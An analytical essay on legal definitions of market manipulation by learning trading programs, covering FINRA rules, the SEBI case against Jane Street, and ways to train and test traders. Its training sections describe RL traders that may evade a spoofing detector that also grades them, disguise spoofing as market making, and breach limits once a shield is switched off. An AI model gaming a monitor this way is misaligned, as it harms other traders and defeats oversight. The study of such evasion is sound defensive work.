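Another part of Rule 5210 already covers unintended trading patterns. When two orders from the same firm trade with each other by accident, FINRA generally treats the trade as genuine. But firms must have procedures reasonably designed to prevent a pattern of such trades by a single algorithm or by related ones.

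### Damage to prices and to liquidity

*How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (Kyle and Viswanathan, 2008) proposes defining manipulation by the harm it does. The term would apply only to schemes that make prices less accurate as signals for allocating resources and also make markets less liquid for people who want to pass on risk.

Requiring both kinds of damage keeps a good deal of ordinary trading from being classed as manipulation. Somebody who buys on better information makes prices more accurate, but market makers lose money to such buyers and may widen their spreads, which makes the market less liquid. An investor who sells a large holding to pay for something else may push the price below the asset's value for a while, without giving anyone a lasting reason to avoid the market. If either kind of damage were enough, the definition might cover both traders. But requiring both also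 excludes any scheme that does only one kind of damage, however severe.

This definition refers to "the violator's intent" to pursue the damaging scheme, although economists often treat it as harm-based. It would not cover a learning trader whose developer had no such scheme in mind. To define manipulation without intent, we have to delete that clause and consider only what the trading did.

Simulations by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how hard that question is. The researchers ran each market twice, with the same traders arriving at the same moments and the same changes in the asset's underlying value, but included a spoofer in only one run. The spoofer kept an order for 200 units just below the best bid. Some of the other traders used the order book to predict prices, and the rest ignored it. The table shows how spoofing changed each group's total gains from trading, averaged over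 the markets tested and measured in the model's price units.

| | Markets with 28 traders | Markets with 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who learned from the order book | −184 | −238 |
| Traders who ignored it | +19 | +40 |
| Both groups together | −165 | −198 |
| Combined loss as a share of all possible gains from trade | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Traders who ignored the order book gained because misled traders bid too much, which let them sell at a higher price. Those who gained had done nothing wrong and probably would not have known why they were doing better. A court's answer to whether spoofing had hurt "investors" would therefore depend on which investors it considered.

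The spoofer's profit also doesn't show how much damage the spoofing does. In a separate set of runs, a trader bought one unit and later sold it. Spoofing raised its average profit by only about four, from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger ones. The comparison with the losses above is rough, because this trader spoofed for a shorter time, but Byrd's simulated market showed the same imbalance between profit and damage.

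Wang and colleagues then let the ordinary traders, now aware of the spoofer, choose their strategies again. Fewer of them used the order book, though in most markets some still did. Total gains usually fell, but the effect was ambiguous in two of the larger markets, where traders had very poor information of their own about the asset's value. Under a strict harm test, the same spoofing orders might therefore be manipulation in one market and lawful in another.

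An investigator who compared prices before and after one large bid would also miss some of the damage. Traders who learned from the order book generally made prices more accurate and raised total gains from trade, even in markets with a spoofer. If spoofing leads some of them to stop learning from the order book, everyone loses part of that benefit, including people who never traded near a fake order.

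Nobody can rerun a real trading day without the suspicious orders, so an expert witness has to estimate what prices would have been, and the other side will hire another expert with a different estimate. Article 12 avoids much of this problem by covering orders that are merely likely to mislead.

A harm test is more promising for benchmark manipulation, because economists have a clear account of the damage. Zhang (2019) explains that manipulation makes benchmarks noisier measures of economic fundamentals, so contracts tied to them protect people less well against risk. It also creates shortages or surpluses of the underlying asset, since the manipulator buys or sells for reasons unrelated to who can best use it. The first effect damages both price accuracy and the transfer of risk, so benchmark manipulation fits the two-part definition fairly well.

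### Presumptions and functions

The law professor Gina-Gail Fletcher also starts from harm, but adds a presumption and a recklessness standard. Under the presumption, once the authorities have proved certain facts, the law treats the trading as manipulative unless the trader shows otherwise. This helps when only the firm running a program can examine its policy. The recklessness standard lets the authorities succeed without proving that anybody wanted the harmful result.

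This leaves part of the mental element in place. As under Rule 10b-5, the outcome would depend on how obvious the danger was. A firm that never looked at its program's orders could be liable, while a careful firm whose program found a manipulative strategy that no researcher had described probably would not be. That seems a fair way to decide who should pay a penalty, but it does not determine whether the strategy was manipulation, because the orders are the same in both cases.

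Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman have proposed a functional standard for civil cases, which looks at what a strategy does instead of what anyone had in mind. (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman also ran the experiment in which a learning trader moved a benchmark.)

A strategy has many effects, so we need a way to tell which one is its function. The hypothetical trader's large bids mislead other traders, but they also add to the exchange's message traffic. Biologists face a similar problem with the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. A common answer is that pumping is its function because pumping explains why animals have hearts. We can likewise ask which effect of a trained policy's orders explains why training kept them. Training kept the hypothetical trader's large bids because they led other traders to raise their own bids, while the added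 message traffic did nothing for the trader's reward.

A functional standard resembles the counterfactual definitions of intent that Ward and colleagues use, so a critic could object that it is still a test of intent. In practice, though, it doesn't require a court to find that a program had a purpose, or to find a person who shared that purpose. The court instead needs evidence of how the strategy makes money, which still requires a reliable simulator or very informative order records. A mistake about how other traders react would lead to a mistake about the strategy's function.

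### Would the trade make sense by itself?

The economic-sense test is whether a trade would have been worth making without the movement it caused in prices or in other traders' beliefs. Financier Worldwide's *How to think about market manipulation* divides a manipulative scheme into a trigger, a nexus and a target. The trigger can be fraud, the use of market power, or trading at a loss to bias a market outcome. The nexus is the price or quantity that the trigger biases, and the target is the position that gains from the bias.

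The trader with a contract on the closing price of a million shares fits this scheme easily. The trigger is the heavy buying in the last minutes, the nexus is the closing price, and the target is the contract. Without the effect on the closing price, the trader would simply have lost money on the shares.

An index fund might make the same purchases at the same cost because it has promised investors that it will match the closing price. It passes the test because it has what Financier Worldwide calls a "standalone legitimate business purpose". A trader who sells at a loss to shed a risky holding also passes. Losing money on a trade is therefore not enough to fail the test, and the investigator has to know what else the trader was trying to achieve or protect.

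*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) argues that this test could make existing American law more effective. US authorities have won few cases over manipulation through real trades, and the paper attributes this to the lack of a general economic framework rather than to gaps in the statutes. It argues that uneconomic trading meets both of the usual legal theories because it feeds false information into the market and helps create an artificial price. The paper builds on a problem raised by Kyle and Viswanathan, who noted that a legal and an illegal scheme can produce identical behaviour and differ only in what the trader privately knows.

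The test can miss spoofing because a cancelled order may cost nothing. Wang and colleagues' spoofer could react infinitely fast, so its large orders never traded and never lost money. To cover spoofing, the test has to consider whether an order had any value by itself, as well as whether it lost money. The large order in the earlier example would fail both versions, since it is worth placing only if other traders react to it.

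Published versions of the test also tend to reintroduce intent. Financier Worldwide describes the trigger as trading "to intentionally incur a loss" and the target as a position "designed to benefit". Neither phrase fits a learning trader very well, but both are easy to drop because the comparison of profits works without them. The round trips of Tsaknaki and colleagues, for example, fail the test regardless of who or what chose them, because without their effect on the price they would only incur trading costs.

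### Jane Street's trades in India

In the best-known current dispute over manipulation through real trades, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accuses the American trading firm Jane Street of a deliberate scheme. Because SEBI alleges intent, the case isn't an example of emergent manipulation, but it is useful here because the two sides disagree about how real trades affected prices.

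The case concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and the options tied to it. An index option pays out based on the index's level when the option expires. A put gains value when the index falls, and a call gains value when it rises, so a trader who expects a fall can buy puts or sell calls.

According to Lokmat Times, SEBI's investigation followed media reports in April 2024 about legal disputes over Jane Street's trading strategies in India. SEBI issued its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* on 3 July 2025. Fortune (2025) names the order's author as Ananth Narayan, a member of SEBI's board. Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, counts 18 option expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 on which SEBI found that the firm had distorted the index.

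SEBI described two strategies, which a legal commentary on Mondaq lists as "Intra-day Index Manipulation" and "Extended Marking the Close". Marking the close means trading heavily near the end of the day to move the closing price. Informist Media's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation* explains the intra-day strategy, which SEBI alleged Jane Street used on at least 15 expiry days. According to SEBI, Jane Street first bought large amounts of the bank shares, which drove the index up. It also built an options position that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares, and the options gained as the index came down.

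SEBI's leading example is 17 January 2024. Lokmat Times reports that Jane Street allegedly bought more than 43.7 billion rupees' worth (roughly $500 million) of bank shares and futures in the first half of that day. It then reversed its share purchases with aggressive selling.

The order barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market, according to NSE's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI also impounded 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, which it considered the unlawful gains. SEBI had not finished its case, so this was not a fine. The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025) puts the group's profits from index options over the same period at about 433 billion rupees, so SEBI was challenging roughly 11% of them.

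Jane Street denies manipulation. When the order came out, the firm explained its trades as index arbitrage, which is lawful and can produce the same pattern. If the index is priced slightly higher in the options market than in the share market, an arbitrageur buys the shares, uses options to bet against the index, and keeps the difference as the two prices come together. An arbitrageur and a manipulator would both leave a record of share purchases in the morning, a bearish options position, and share sales later.

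The relative size of the two positions helps to distinguish arbitrage from manipulation. If a firm buys shares worth 100 million rupees and its options act like a 100 million rupee bet against the index, a 1% fall costs it a million on the shares and earns it a million on the options, so its profit has to come from the original difference in prices. If the options act like a 500 million rupee bet, the same fall earns five million on them, for a net gain of four million. Arbitrage would then explain only a fifth of the options position. Informist Media quotes SEBI's finding that the group ran "by far the largest risks" in futures and options on expiry days, which suggests that SEBI had such a mismatch in mind. A large options position can still be honest, for example if the firm expects the index to fall, but then the firm has to explain why it was also buying the shares.

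The firm's lawyers have also disputed that its trades moved the index. At a hearing reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), they argued that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of its trading and had risen when it sold. This argument is stronger against a claim that the firm controlled the index than against the claim that it influenced the index. If the shares would have risen 1% without the firm's selling and rose only 0.4% with it, the selling took 0.6 percentage points off the index. SEBI has a similar problem, because a fall during heavy selling doesn't prove that the selling caused it.

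In September 2026, the firm told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that surveillance reports from the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own inquiries had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those findings help the firm less if the reviewers examined only the share trades, because they could easily have missed a scheme whose profit came from options. However, Informist Media reports that SEBI had sent the firm a cautionary letter before the order, which makes it harder for the firm to argue that the accusation came as a surprise.

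So far the appeal has been mostly about documents. Jane Street complained that SEBI was biased and had withheld crucial material, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*. The firm wants order logs showing times, prices, quantities and the other party to each trade. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). SEBI also argued that the other parties' identities were irrelevant because it had not accused any of them of colluding.

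Whether SEBI is right about that depends partly on how one defines manipulation. The names matter little if the offence is creating a misleading appearance of trading, but they matter more if the offence is causing harm, because they would help to show who traded at distorted prices and who gained from them.

Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal heard both sides and, on 21 October 2026, reserved its order on the documents. SEBI said the matter was still under investigation. SEBI had lifted the trading ban after the firm deposited the disputed money in escrow, but Deccan Chronicle reported earlier in October that Jane Street had not resumed trading in India. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the firm manipulated the index.

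### Four cases under five definitions

The table applies each definition to four cases. The market maker quotes at several prices on both sides of the book. The large order comes from the Amazon example of Cartea and colleagues, and its owner can do better if it fills. The benchmark trader has a contract on the closing price. The last column assumes SEBI's account of Jane Street's trading is correct, though the firm disputes it, and ignores FINRA's lack of authority in India.

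| Does the definition cover it? | Two-sided market maker | Large order its owner would gladly see filled | Benchmark trader | Jane Street, on SEBI's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's two patterns | Yes, read literally | No, since it is one order at the best price | No, since the trades are real | No, since the trades are real |
| Kyle and Viswanathan, without the intent clause | No | Unclear, since nobody has measured the damage | Probably | Only with proof of damage to liquidity too |
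| Fletcher's presumption and recklessness | No, though the firm might have to explain its quotes | Depends on proof of harm and on what the firm knew | Probably | Probably |
| Functional civil standard | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Economic sense | No | No if the alternative is no order, yes if it is a small order | Yes | Yes, unless arbitrage explains the trades |

The benchmark trader is the easiest case for every definition except FINRA's, which was written for a different kind of conduct. This matters because American courts struggle with manipulation through real trades. A regulator who knows about the outside contract can compare two sums of money without arguing about anyone's state of mind. The main difficulty is finding the contract, which may be with a private counterparty and absent from exchange records.

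The definitions disagree most about a large order that its owner would be glad to have filled. Both the economic-sense test and the formal definitions of intent give different answers depending on whether the investigator compares the large order with no order or with a small one. A firm's lawyers will prefer the first comparison, although only the second addresses the order's size.

To apply four of the five definitions to Jane Street, the tribunal would need to know how much the firm's trades moved the index and how closely the shares and options matched. Both facts are disputed, and neither depends on whether a person or a learning algorithm chose the trades.

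### Fischel and Ross's objection

Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in a 1991 *Harvard Law Review* article that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation for real trades. They thought nobody had found a satisfactory objective definition. Calling a price "artificial" presupposes knowledge of the right price, and calling a trade an interference with supply and demand fails because every trade is part of supply and demand. The remaining test is the trader's bad intent, which they considered a poor reason to prohibit an otherwise lawful trade. Fictitious trades could remain illegal as fraud.

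They also thought that manipulation by real trades would usually defeat itself. Someone who buys enough shares to raise the price must later sell them, which pushes the price back down. The trader pays rising prices while buying, receives falling prices while selling, and pays trading costs both times. If they are right, a ban achieves little and makes honest traders nervous.

The self-defeat argument fails for several schemes in this field. The benchmark trader can afford to lose on the shares because the profit comes from a contract. A spoofer has no large holding to sell, because the large orders never traded. And if buying slowly moves the price more than selling quickly does, as in the market Tsaknaki and colleagues describe, even a simple round trip can be profitable. Fischel and Ross's argument is stronger for a trader who has no outside contract, in a market where purchases and sales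 of the same size move the price equally. A regulator short of staff could reasonably leave such traders alone.

Their complaint about definitions is also somewhat weaker now than it was in 1991. The economic-sense test and the functional standard compare a strategy's value with and without its effect on others, so neither needs the idea of an artificial price. This comparison can be difficult, but it isn't circular. Their worry about mistakes still applies, and the Jane Street dispute illustrates it well, because a skilled arbitrageur and a manipulator can leave such similar records.

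### Fair warning and useful market making

A second group of objections concerns fairness, since people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. Intent has traditionally helped, because a person who means to deceive other traders can hardly be surprised that deception is illegal. Harm-based definitions remove that safeguard. Whether an order does harm also depends partly on how other traders react to it. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the same orders did clear damage in some markets and had ambiguous effects in others.

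A rule like FINRA's gives firms better warning, because they can check their own order records against a list. But better warning also makes it easier to stay just outside the rule, for example by placing one bid instead of three. The vague phrase "frequent pattern" probably helps to prevent this, but it also gives firms less warning.

One reply is that the firm, unlike the traders who react to its orders, chose to run the program and can test it first. It can use a simulator to compare the program's profits with and without other traders' reactions, which is the comparison the economic-sense test requires. Another reply is to match the definition to the penalty. A regulator could rely on a listed pattern to order a program to stop, on an economic or functional test to recover the profits, and on intent to send someone to prison. The order to stop would then warn the firm before it faced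 a harsher penalty. This works less well against a strategy that does most of its damage in one afternoon.

The concern about market making is more practical, and one can put rough numbers on it. Suppose a market maker quotes *h* cents above and below an asset's value, and occasionally news moves that value by eight cents. If a share *p* of its fills go to traders who react to the news before it can cancel, its average profit per share is

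(1 − p)h + p(h − 8) = h − 8p.

The market maker breaks even when *h* is 8*p*. If 5% of its fills come too late, it has to quote at least 0.4 cents from the value. If a broad rule on cancellations makes its compliance department slow the program down, and the share rises to 15%, it has to quote at least 1.2 cents away, so the minimum spread that ordinary investors pay triples. A market maker quoting $101.01 and $101.03, one cent on either side of the midpoint, would then lose money.

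The same problem arises with fees on cancelled orders, which some economists have proposed as a deterrent. Wang and colleagues note the objection that such fees could discourage people who supply liquidity and delay a market's recovery from a crash. The fees would also apply to every cancellation, and since most cancellations are ordinary, honest traders would pay nearly all of them.

The reply is to narrow the forbidden pattern. FINRA could add a fifth element to Type 1, requiring that the party usually withdraws its orders when someone begins to fill them. That would protect the honest market maker, which is willing to buy at its own bid unless something has changed, and would still cover Coscia. But it would leave out the Amazon market maker, which is also willing to buy. It would also be hard to apply to traders like those at Mizuho, whose large orders rarely began to fill. To reach the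 hypothetical learning trader, the rule would also need to drop its requirement of several orders at various prices.

An exchange can also make spoofing harder without defining it. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the best few prices on each side of the order book while showing the rest. A spoofer would have to place its large orders further from the best price for others to see them, and it could no longer easily tell how many other orders would have to be filled before its own, which it doesn't want filled. Nobody would have to prove anything about a program or its developer. But honest traders would lose the same information, and in these simulations their use of it had usually made prices more accurate and trading more worthwhile.

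## Can a trader be trained not to manipulate?

Training can make a trading program much less likely to spoof, but nobody has yet shown that it stops the program from manipulating the market. A developer can limit the program's actions, change its reward, restrict the information it receives, and test it before release, but each of these measures can also make a legitimate trading program perform worse.

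In the best-known experiment, Byrd used his spoofing detector to steer learning traders away from the strategy that the unguided trader had found. The detector's scores fell by more than 90%, but the fast traders who read the order book still lost about fifty times as much as they did alongside an honest trader.

### Steering with a detector

Θ is the detector's score for an account's last twenty order messages, from 0 for innocent to 1 for spoofing. Byrd tried two ways of using this score while training a new program.

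Reward shaping reduces the credit for suspicious profits. When the program sells its shares for a gain of r, it receives

r′ = r × (1 − Θ).

With a score of 0.8, a gain of $1,000 counts as only $200. Losses still count in full.

Even after its profit is scaled down, however, spoofing can still earn more than honest trading. If spoofing earns $1,000 and honest trading earns $20, spoofing remains the better choice until the score passes 0.98. In Byrd's market, the unguided trader earned $61,764 a day with an average score of 0.755. Scaling that down leaves roughly $15,000, about thirty times the honest policy's $517. The new reward therefore favours any strategy that earns a lot and scores low, whether or not it misleads anyone.

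Action reranking leaves the reward alone and changes how the program chooses. Byrd's programs choose partly at random, with better odds for actions that have higher Q-scores. Before each choice, reranking adds every possible action in turn to the recent messages and runs the detector on the result. The probability of choosing action a in state s becomes

P(a | s) = e^[Q(s, a) × (1 − Θₐ)] / Σⱼ e^[Q(s, j) × (1 − Θⱼ)],

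where Θₐ is the detector's score with a as the latest action, and the sum covers all the available actions.

Suppose that posting a large order has a Q-score of 3 and waiting has a Q-score of 1. Without the detector, the program posts 88% of the time. If the detector gives posting a score of 0.9 and waiting a score of 0, the program posts 33% of the time. Even a detector score of 1 leaves a 27% chance of posting, because the formula only reduces the Q-score to zero. The formula also makes a suspect action more likely if its Q-score is negative. If posting had a Q-score of −2, a detector score of 0.9 would raise its probability from 5% to 23%. Losing trades and message charges can make Q-scores negative, though Byrd doesn't report how often they did. Subtracting a large penalty from a suspect action's Q-score would avoid both problems.

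| Trader | Detector score | Trader's average daily profit | Average daily loss for each of nine fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Handwritten spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | $158,853 |
| Unguided learning trader | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Guided by action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

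Both methods also eliminated the unguided trader's rare but enormous losses and cut the fast traders' losses by almost 90%.

### Did the spoofing stop?

Byrd concludes that the guided traders made good profits "without learning to spoof". He is right under his explicit definition of spoofing as a high detector score. But the same detector both guided the traders and graded them, so a trader that found a way to mislead others that the detector missed would have kept its full reward and received a good grade. The detector also ignores order size, so it scores a bid for 2,500 shares the same as a bid for one.

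The fast traders' losses suggest that some manipulation remained. The trader guided by reranking had a twentieth of the handwritten spoofing policy's score, but the fast traders lost more than half as much to it as to the spoofing policy. This comparison is rough, because the two may have used different order sizes. The score was also 40% lower with reranking than with reward shaping, but the fast traders' losses were only 2.5% lower.

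There is a more innocent explanation. The honest policy earned about a fortieth of what the guided traders did, but it is a poor comparison because it never left an order waiting in the book. Byrd's fast traders react to any large bid, even one from a trader who really wants the shares, so an honest trader that posted large bids might also have cost them a good deal.

Other experiments make the less innocent explanation plausible. Byrd cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer trained against a detector learned to disguise its orders as market making. Nandi and colleagues found that an automated search found order patterns that gained from moving the price without triggering the researchers' conduct rules, although the patterns lost money overall.

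A version of the counterfactual test for intent would largely settle the question. Byrd could switch off learning in a guided trader and run the same simulated days twice, with its waiting orders visible to the fast traders in one run and hidden in the other. The difference in the guided trader's profit between the runs is what it gains from other traders' reactions to its orders.

That difference needs a baseline, because honest traders can also gain from such reactions. When Nandi and colleagues measured a similar difference in their simulator, a patient, legitimate market maker gained more than the manipulative strategies. Byrd would therefore need an honest trader that posts bids of the same size at the same distance from the best price, and cancels them only when its estimate of the share's value falls. If the guided trader gained about as much from visibility as this honest trader,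 the guidance probably worked. If it gained far more, it had probably found a form of spoofing that the detector missed. Byrd could also check how often the guided trader cancelled a large bid just after selling, and whether it withdrew large bids when somebody began to fill them.

### Taking actions away

The surest way to prevent spoofing is to bar the trader from placing the orders it requires. Byrd's restricted trader, which could not place waiting orders, had a detector score of practically zero and earned $405 a day. *The Agentic Regulator*, which Byrd co-wrote, says a profit-seeking trader could discover spoofing "so long as it could place and cancel limit orders". A program that only buys and sells immediately can do without limit orders, but a market maker's business depends on placing and cancelling them.

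A cap on the total size of waiting orders is a milder restriction. Nandi and colleagues tested caps based on the quantity that other traders normally offered at the best prices. With a cap of twice that quantity, the largest gain their searches found from moving the price was roughly 40% smaller. When simulated prices reacted only to orders near the best price, the same cap removed at most a quarter of the gain and sometimes none of it. It also reduced the patient market maker's trading volume by 31%, without detectably changing its profit. Halving the cap removed about 60% to 67% of the gain but almost shut the larger market makers out of the market.

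In another test, blocking new orders from any account that had recently cancelled more than 90% of its orders reduced a large market maker's volume by 9%. The reduction could be much larger on a real exchange, since traders in US stocks cancel 97% of their orders before any trade.

None of these limits prevents manipulation through real trades, such as the round trips of Tsaknaki and colleagues. Their trader profits by buying in small steps and selling in one block, so a developer could try making every trade the same size. In their model, a round trip of m trades of size v then has an expected profit of

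m × (½θv^(1+δ) − κv²),

whatever the order of the purchases and sales. With the paper's values for θ, δ and κ, this is negative for any trade larger than about 0.137 units. Fixing the size at 0.2 would therefore make every round trip unprofitable on average. But a program working through a client's order couldn't trade more when many shares were on offer, or finish off an odd remainder.

### Limits that the trader cannot override

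A developer can also leave the actions available and correct them as the program trades. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, trained a program to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two simulated exchanges. Each minute, it chose how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept. Separate software, which they call a shield, then changed any choice that broke a limit to the nearest permitted one. The limits kept the program from selling more than 10% of a minute's trading volume or accepting a price too far below the best bid.

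The limits cost very little. Borjigin and He measured how far the average selling price fell short of the price at the start, in hundredths of a percent. The shortfall was 2.15 with the shield and 2.05 for a similar program without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On a $10 million order, it amounts to $100. The unshielded program broke a limit 1.7 times a day on average. (The violation counts need some caution, because the paper records none for a strategy that sold everything at once and took nearly all of a minute's volume.)

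Tightening the cap to 5% raised the shortfall to about 3.5, while loosening it from 10% to 50% reduced the shortfall only to about 1.85. In a thinner market, the shielded program again did slightly worse than the unshielded one, by about 0.1.

Training had also penalised the program for attempting to break the limits. Yet when the researchers switched off the shield mid-run, the program soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, so the shield had been preventing violations that training hadn't. Byrd's reranking may have the same weakness, since it leaves the rewards for spoofing unchanged and filters the program's choices afterwards. A firm that relies on either method has to make sure nobody turns it off.

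The shield guarantees that the program stays within its limits, whereas Byrd's detector only makes spoofing less likely. But this work addresses a much easier problem, because software can check a volume cap one order at a time, while spoofing depends on a sequence of orders and how others react to it. The program was also only allowed to sell, so it could not have used a false bid to help a sale. Borjigin and He propose cryptographic proofs that would let a firm show a regulator it had kept to the limits without revealing its trades. They simulated this step without producing any actual proofs, and such a proof would cover only the written limits.

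### Changing what the trader is paid for

A trader rewarded for the firm's benchmark contracts may learn to move the benchmark, as Shearer and Rauterberg found in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022). In the earlier example, buying near the close loses $20,000 on the shares and adds $50,000 to the value of a contract. The trader's reward for this is $30,000 if the contract is counted and a loss of $20,000 if it isn't.

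The program's reward matters more here than the information it receives. A program with no information about the contract can still learn to push the price up if its reward includes the contract's profits and the firm usually gains from a higher price.

Leaving the contract out of the program's reward makes honest risk management harder. A firm that gains when the closing price rises may sell some shares to protect itself against a fall. A program rewarded only for its share trading and penalized for its holdings would try to buy those shares back, because the penalty counts the protective position as a risk. A developer with a simulator could avoid this by including the contract in the reward but valuing it at the closing price from a second run without the program's orders. The program would then learn to protect the firm against price movements without gaining from those it caused. This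 works only as well as the simulator predicts the price without those orders.

Another option is to train the program in a market where other traders react to its trades but ignore its waiting orders. Spoofing then earns nothing, so training does not reinforce it. Removing the reaction to trades as well would be a mistake, because the program needs to learn that large trades move prices. In Borjigin and He's market, selling everything at once produced a shortfall of 5.5, more than twice that of the shielded program. However, an honest market maker also needs to know how others will respond to its quotes, which it cannot learn if they ignore its waiting orders.

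Raising the penalty for holding shares, α, makes spoofing less attractive in the model of Cartea and colleagues, but a penalty high enough to guarantee that spoofing stops would also end market making.

A smaller increase might still help. At 0.1 cents, a Cisco market maker that holds one unit in a sell-heavy book no longer gains from posting a large buy order, if we ignore later steps. But it also stops posting honest buy orders there, when many people want to sell. With four units, it would do better to sell one immediately and pay half the spread than to wait for a buyer, so it would be taking liquidity when its job is to provide it. A moderate increase can also change the kind of manipulation. At higher values of α, the Cisco strategy no longer benefits when its large order fills, which brings it closer to spoofing as American law defines it.

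### Withholding information

A developer could instead hide the volume imbalance from the program. In Cartea and colleagues' model, the program would then see only its own holding. If its large buy order didn't fill, its holding would stay the same, and a fixed policy would repeat the same action. The program could not switch to selling, so the usual form of spoofing would be impossible. If the large order did fill, the holding would change and the program could switch sides, so it could still manipulate the market for a round-trip trade.

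This protection works only if the program has no memory and no other clues to the imbalance. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that firms' trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, with volume imbalance among the most important. A program with that many inputs could probably infer the imbalance from others, such as recent trades. Hiding the imbalance would also hurt honest market makers, which use it to anticipate price changes and avoid trading at outdated prices.

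### Testing before release

A developer can use Cartea and colleagues' conditions on fill probabilities to check quickly whether a market makes spoofing worthwhile. The conditions are too broad to decide whether a program should be approved. The two main ones held in all six Nasdaq stocks, so a firm that refused to release a program wherever they held would not make markets in any of those stocks. The conditions are more useful for deciding which programs need closer testing.

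A developer can read the whole policy of a very simple program. If holdings range from −5 to 5 and the order book has three states, there are only 33 situations to check for a large order on one side followed by an order on the other. A program with hundreds of inputs has too many situations to list, so the developer has to test it in a simulator. Useful tests include having another trader start to fill its large orders, and hiding those orders from other traders to see how much of its profit disappears.

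A test with no alerts may provide no evidence about the trader's behavior. If a firm's software rejects any order that would bring the total waiting on one side above 200 shares, and its detector alerts only at 300, the detector can never alert, whatever orders the program submits. Nandi and colleagues prove a general version of this point and recommend recording rejected orders as well as accepted ones.

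They also tested traders built on language models, which a developer can instruct not to manipulate. Without any limits on its orders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced that to 2 of 30. Software that rejected such orders reduced it to zero, but under the full set of limits Sonnet completed about 15% less two-sided trading. Most of the rejected orders had broken a limit on quoting at several prices, a normal practice in market making. The same reminder reduced the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's two-sided trading by about a fifth, with no detectable reduction in alerts.

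None of the alerts in these sessions was for spoofing, so the experiment can't show whether a reminder would prevent it. Sonnet refused to help search for spoofing strategies that would avoid detection in all 240 attempts. That is encouraging, but emergent manipulation arises without anyone asking for a spoofing strategy.

The results of all simulator tests depend on how the simulated traders react. Nandi and colleagues mostly assume in their main simulator that larger displayed orders move prices more. But in ABIDES, the market simulator that Byrd used, they found that displaying six times the normal quantity at the best price moved the price no further after one second than displaying the normal quantity. A developer who used only the first simulator could overestimate the gain from very large orders and underestimate the effect of smaller ones. Testing a program in several simulators whose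 traders react differently would reduce that risk. The developer would also need to repeat the tests if the program continued to learn after release. The tests would need to include other learning traders too, since Cartea and colleagues' two market makers changed their strategies when they learned in the same market.

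## Who is answerable when nobody intended it?

The firm that runs the program is usually answerable, and sometimes so is the broker that passes on its orders. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK require many of these firms to test, limit and watch their trading programs. They can penalise a firm that fails to do so without having to prove that anybody manipulated the market. But some American trading firms fall outside these duties, and a firm can carry out every required test and still release a program that learns to spoof.

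### American brokers and futures firms

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade on an exchange themselves or let customers trade there in the broker's name. These brokers must have automatic checks that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if it is too large, its price looks like a mistake, or it would take the customer past a credit limit. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself.

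Liability under the SEC's market access rule doesn't depend on intent. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital switched on new software that malfunctioned while handling 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes the software sent more than four million orders to the market, and Knight lost over $460 million. Nobody intended this, but the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

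Checks on individual orders are much worse at catching spoofing. A bid for 200 shares one cent below the best price is neither too large nor oddly priced, and the hypothetical learning trader could send thousands of these bids without setting off a check. However, when the SEC adopted the rule, it counted monitoring for manipulation after trading among the obligations that a broker's controls must meet. The broker then has to tell a spoofer from a market maker using only its own customers' orders.

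Since 2017, FINRA has also required anyone at a member firm who is mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to pass an exam and register. The same requirement applies to the people who supervise that work day to day. Registration doesn't make a developer liable for whatever a program learns, but it makes it harder for a firm to claim that nobody was responsible for the program.

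In futures markets, the CFTC's Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently. A firm can break this rule without any other offence if its system of supervision was inadequate, or if it had a good system and didn't use it.

A firm that trades only its own money often doesn't have to register with the CFTC, and the duty then doesn't apply to it. The CFTC tried to close this gap in 2015 by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, which would have made some of these firms register and test their algorithms. Firms objected strongly to a part that would have given the CFTC access to their source code. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and instead adopted principles that require exchanges to have rules and controls against disruption from electronic trading. The firms most likely to train a learning trader for futures may therefore owe their testing duties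 mainly to an exchange and to the broker that clears their trades.

### Testing duties in the EU and the UK

European law puts the duties directly on the firm that runs the algorithm. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms, requires the firm to have controls to ensure that its trading systems "cannot be used for any purpose" contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. A firm whose program had learned to spoof could argue that nobody used it for that purpose. The more specific duties in RTS 6, a technical standard the European Commission adopted in 2016, weaken this argument.

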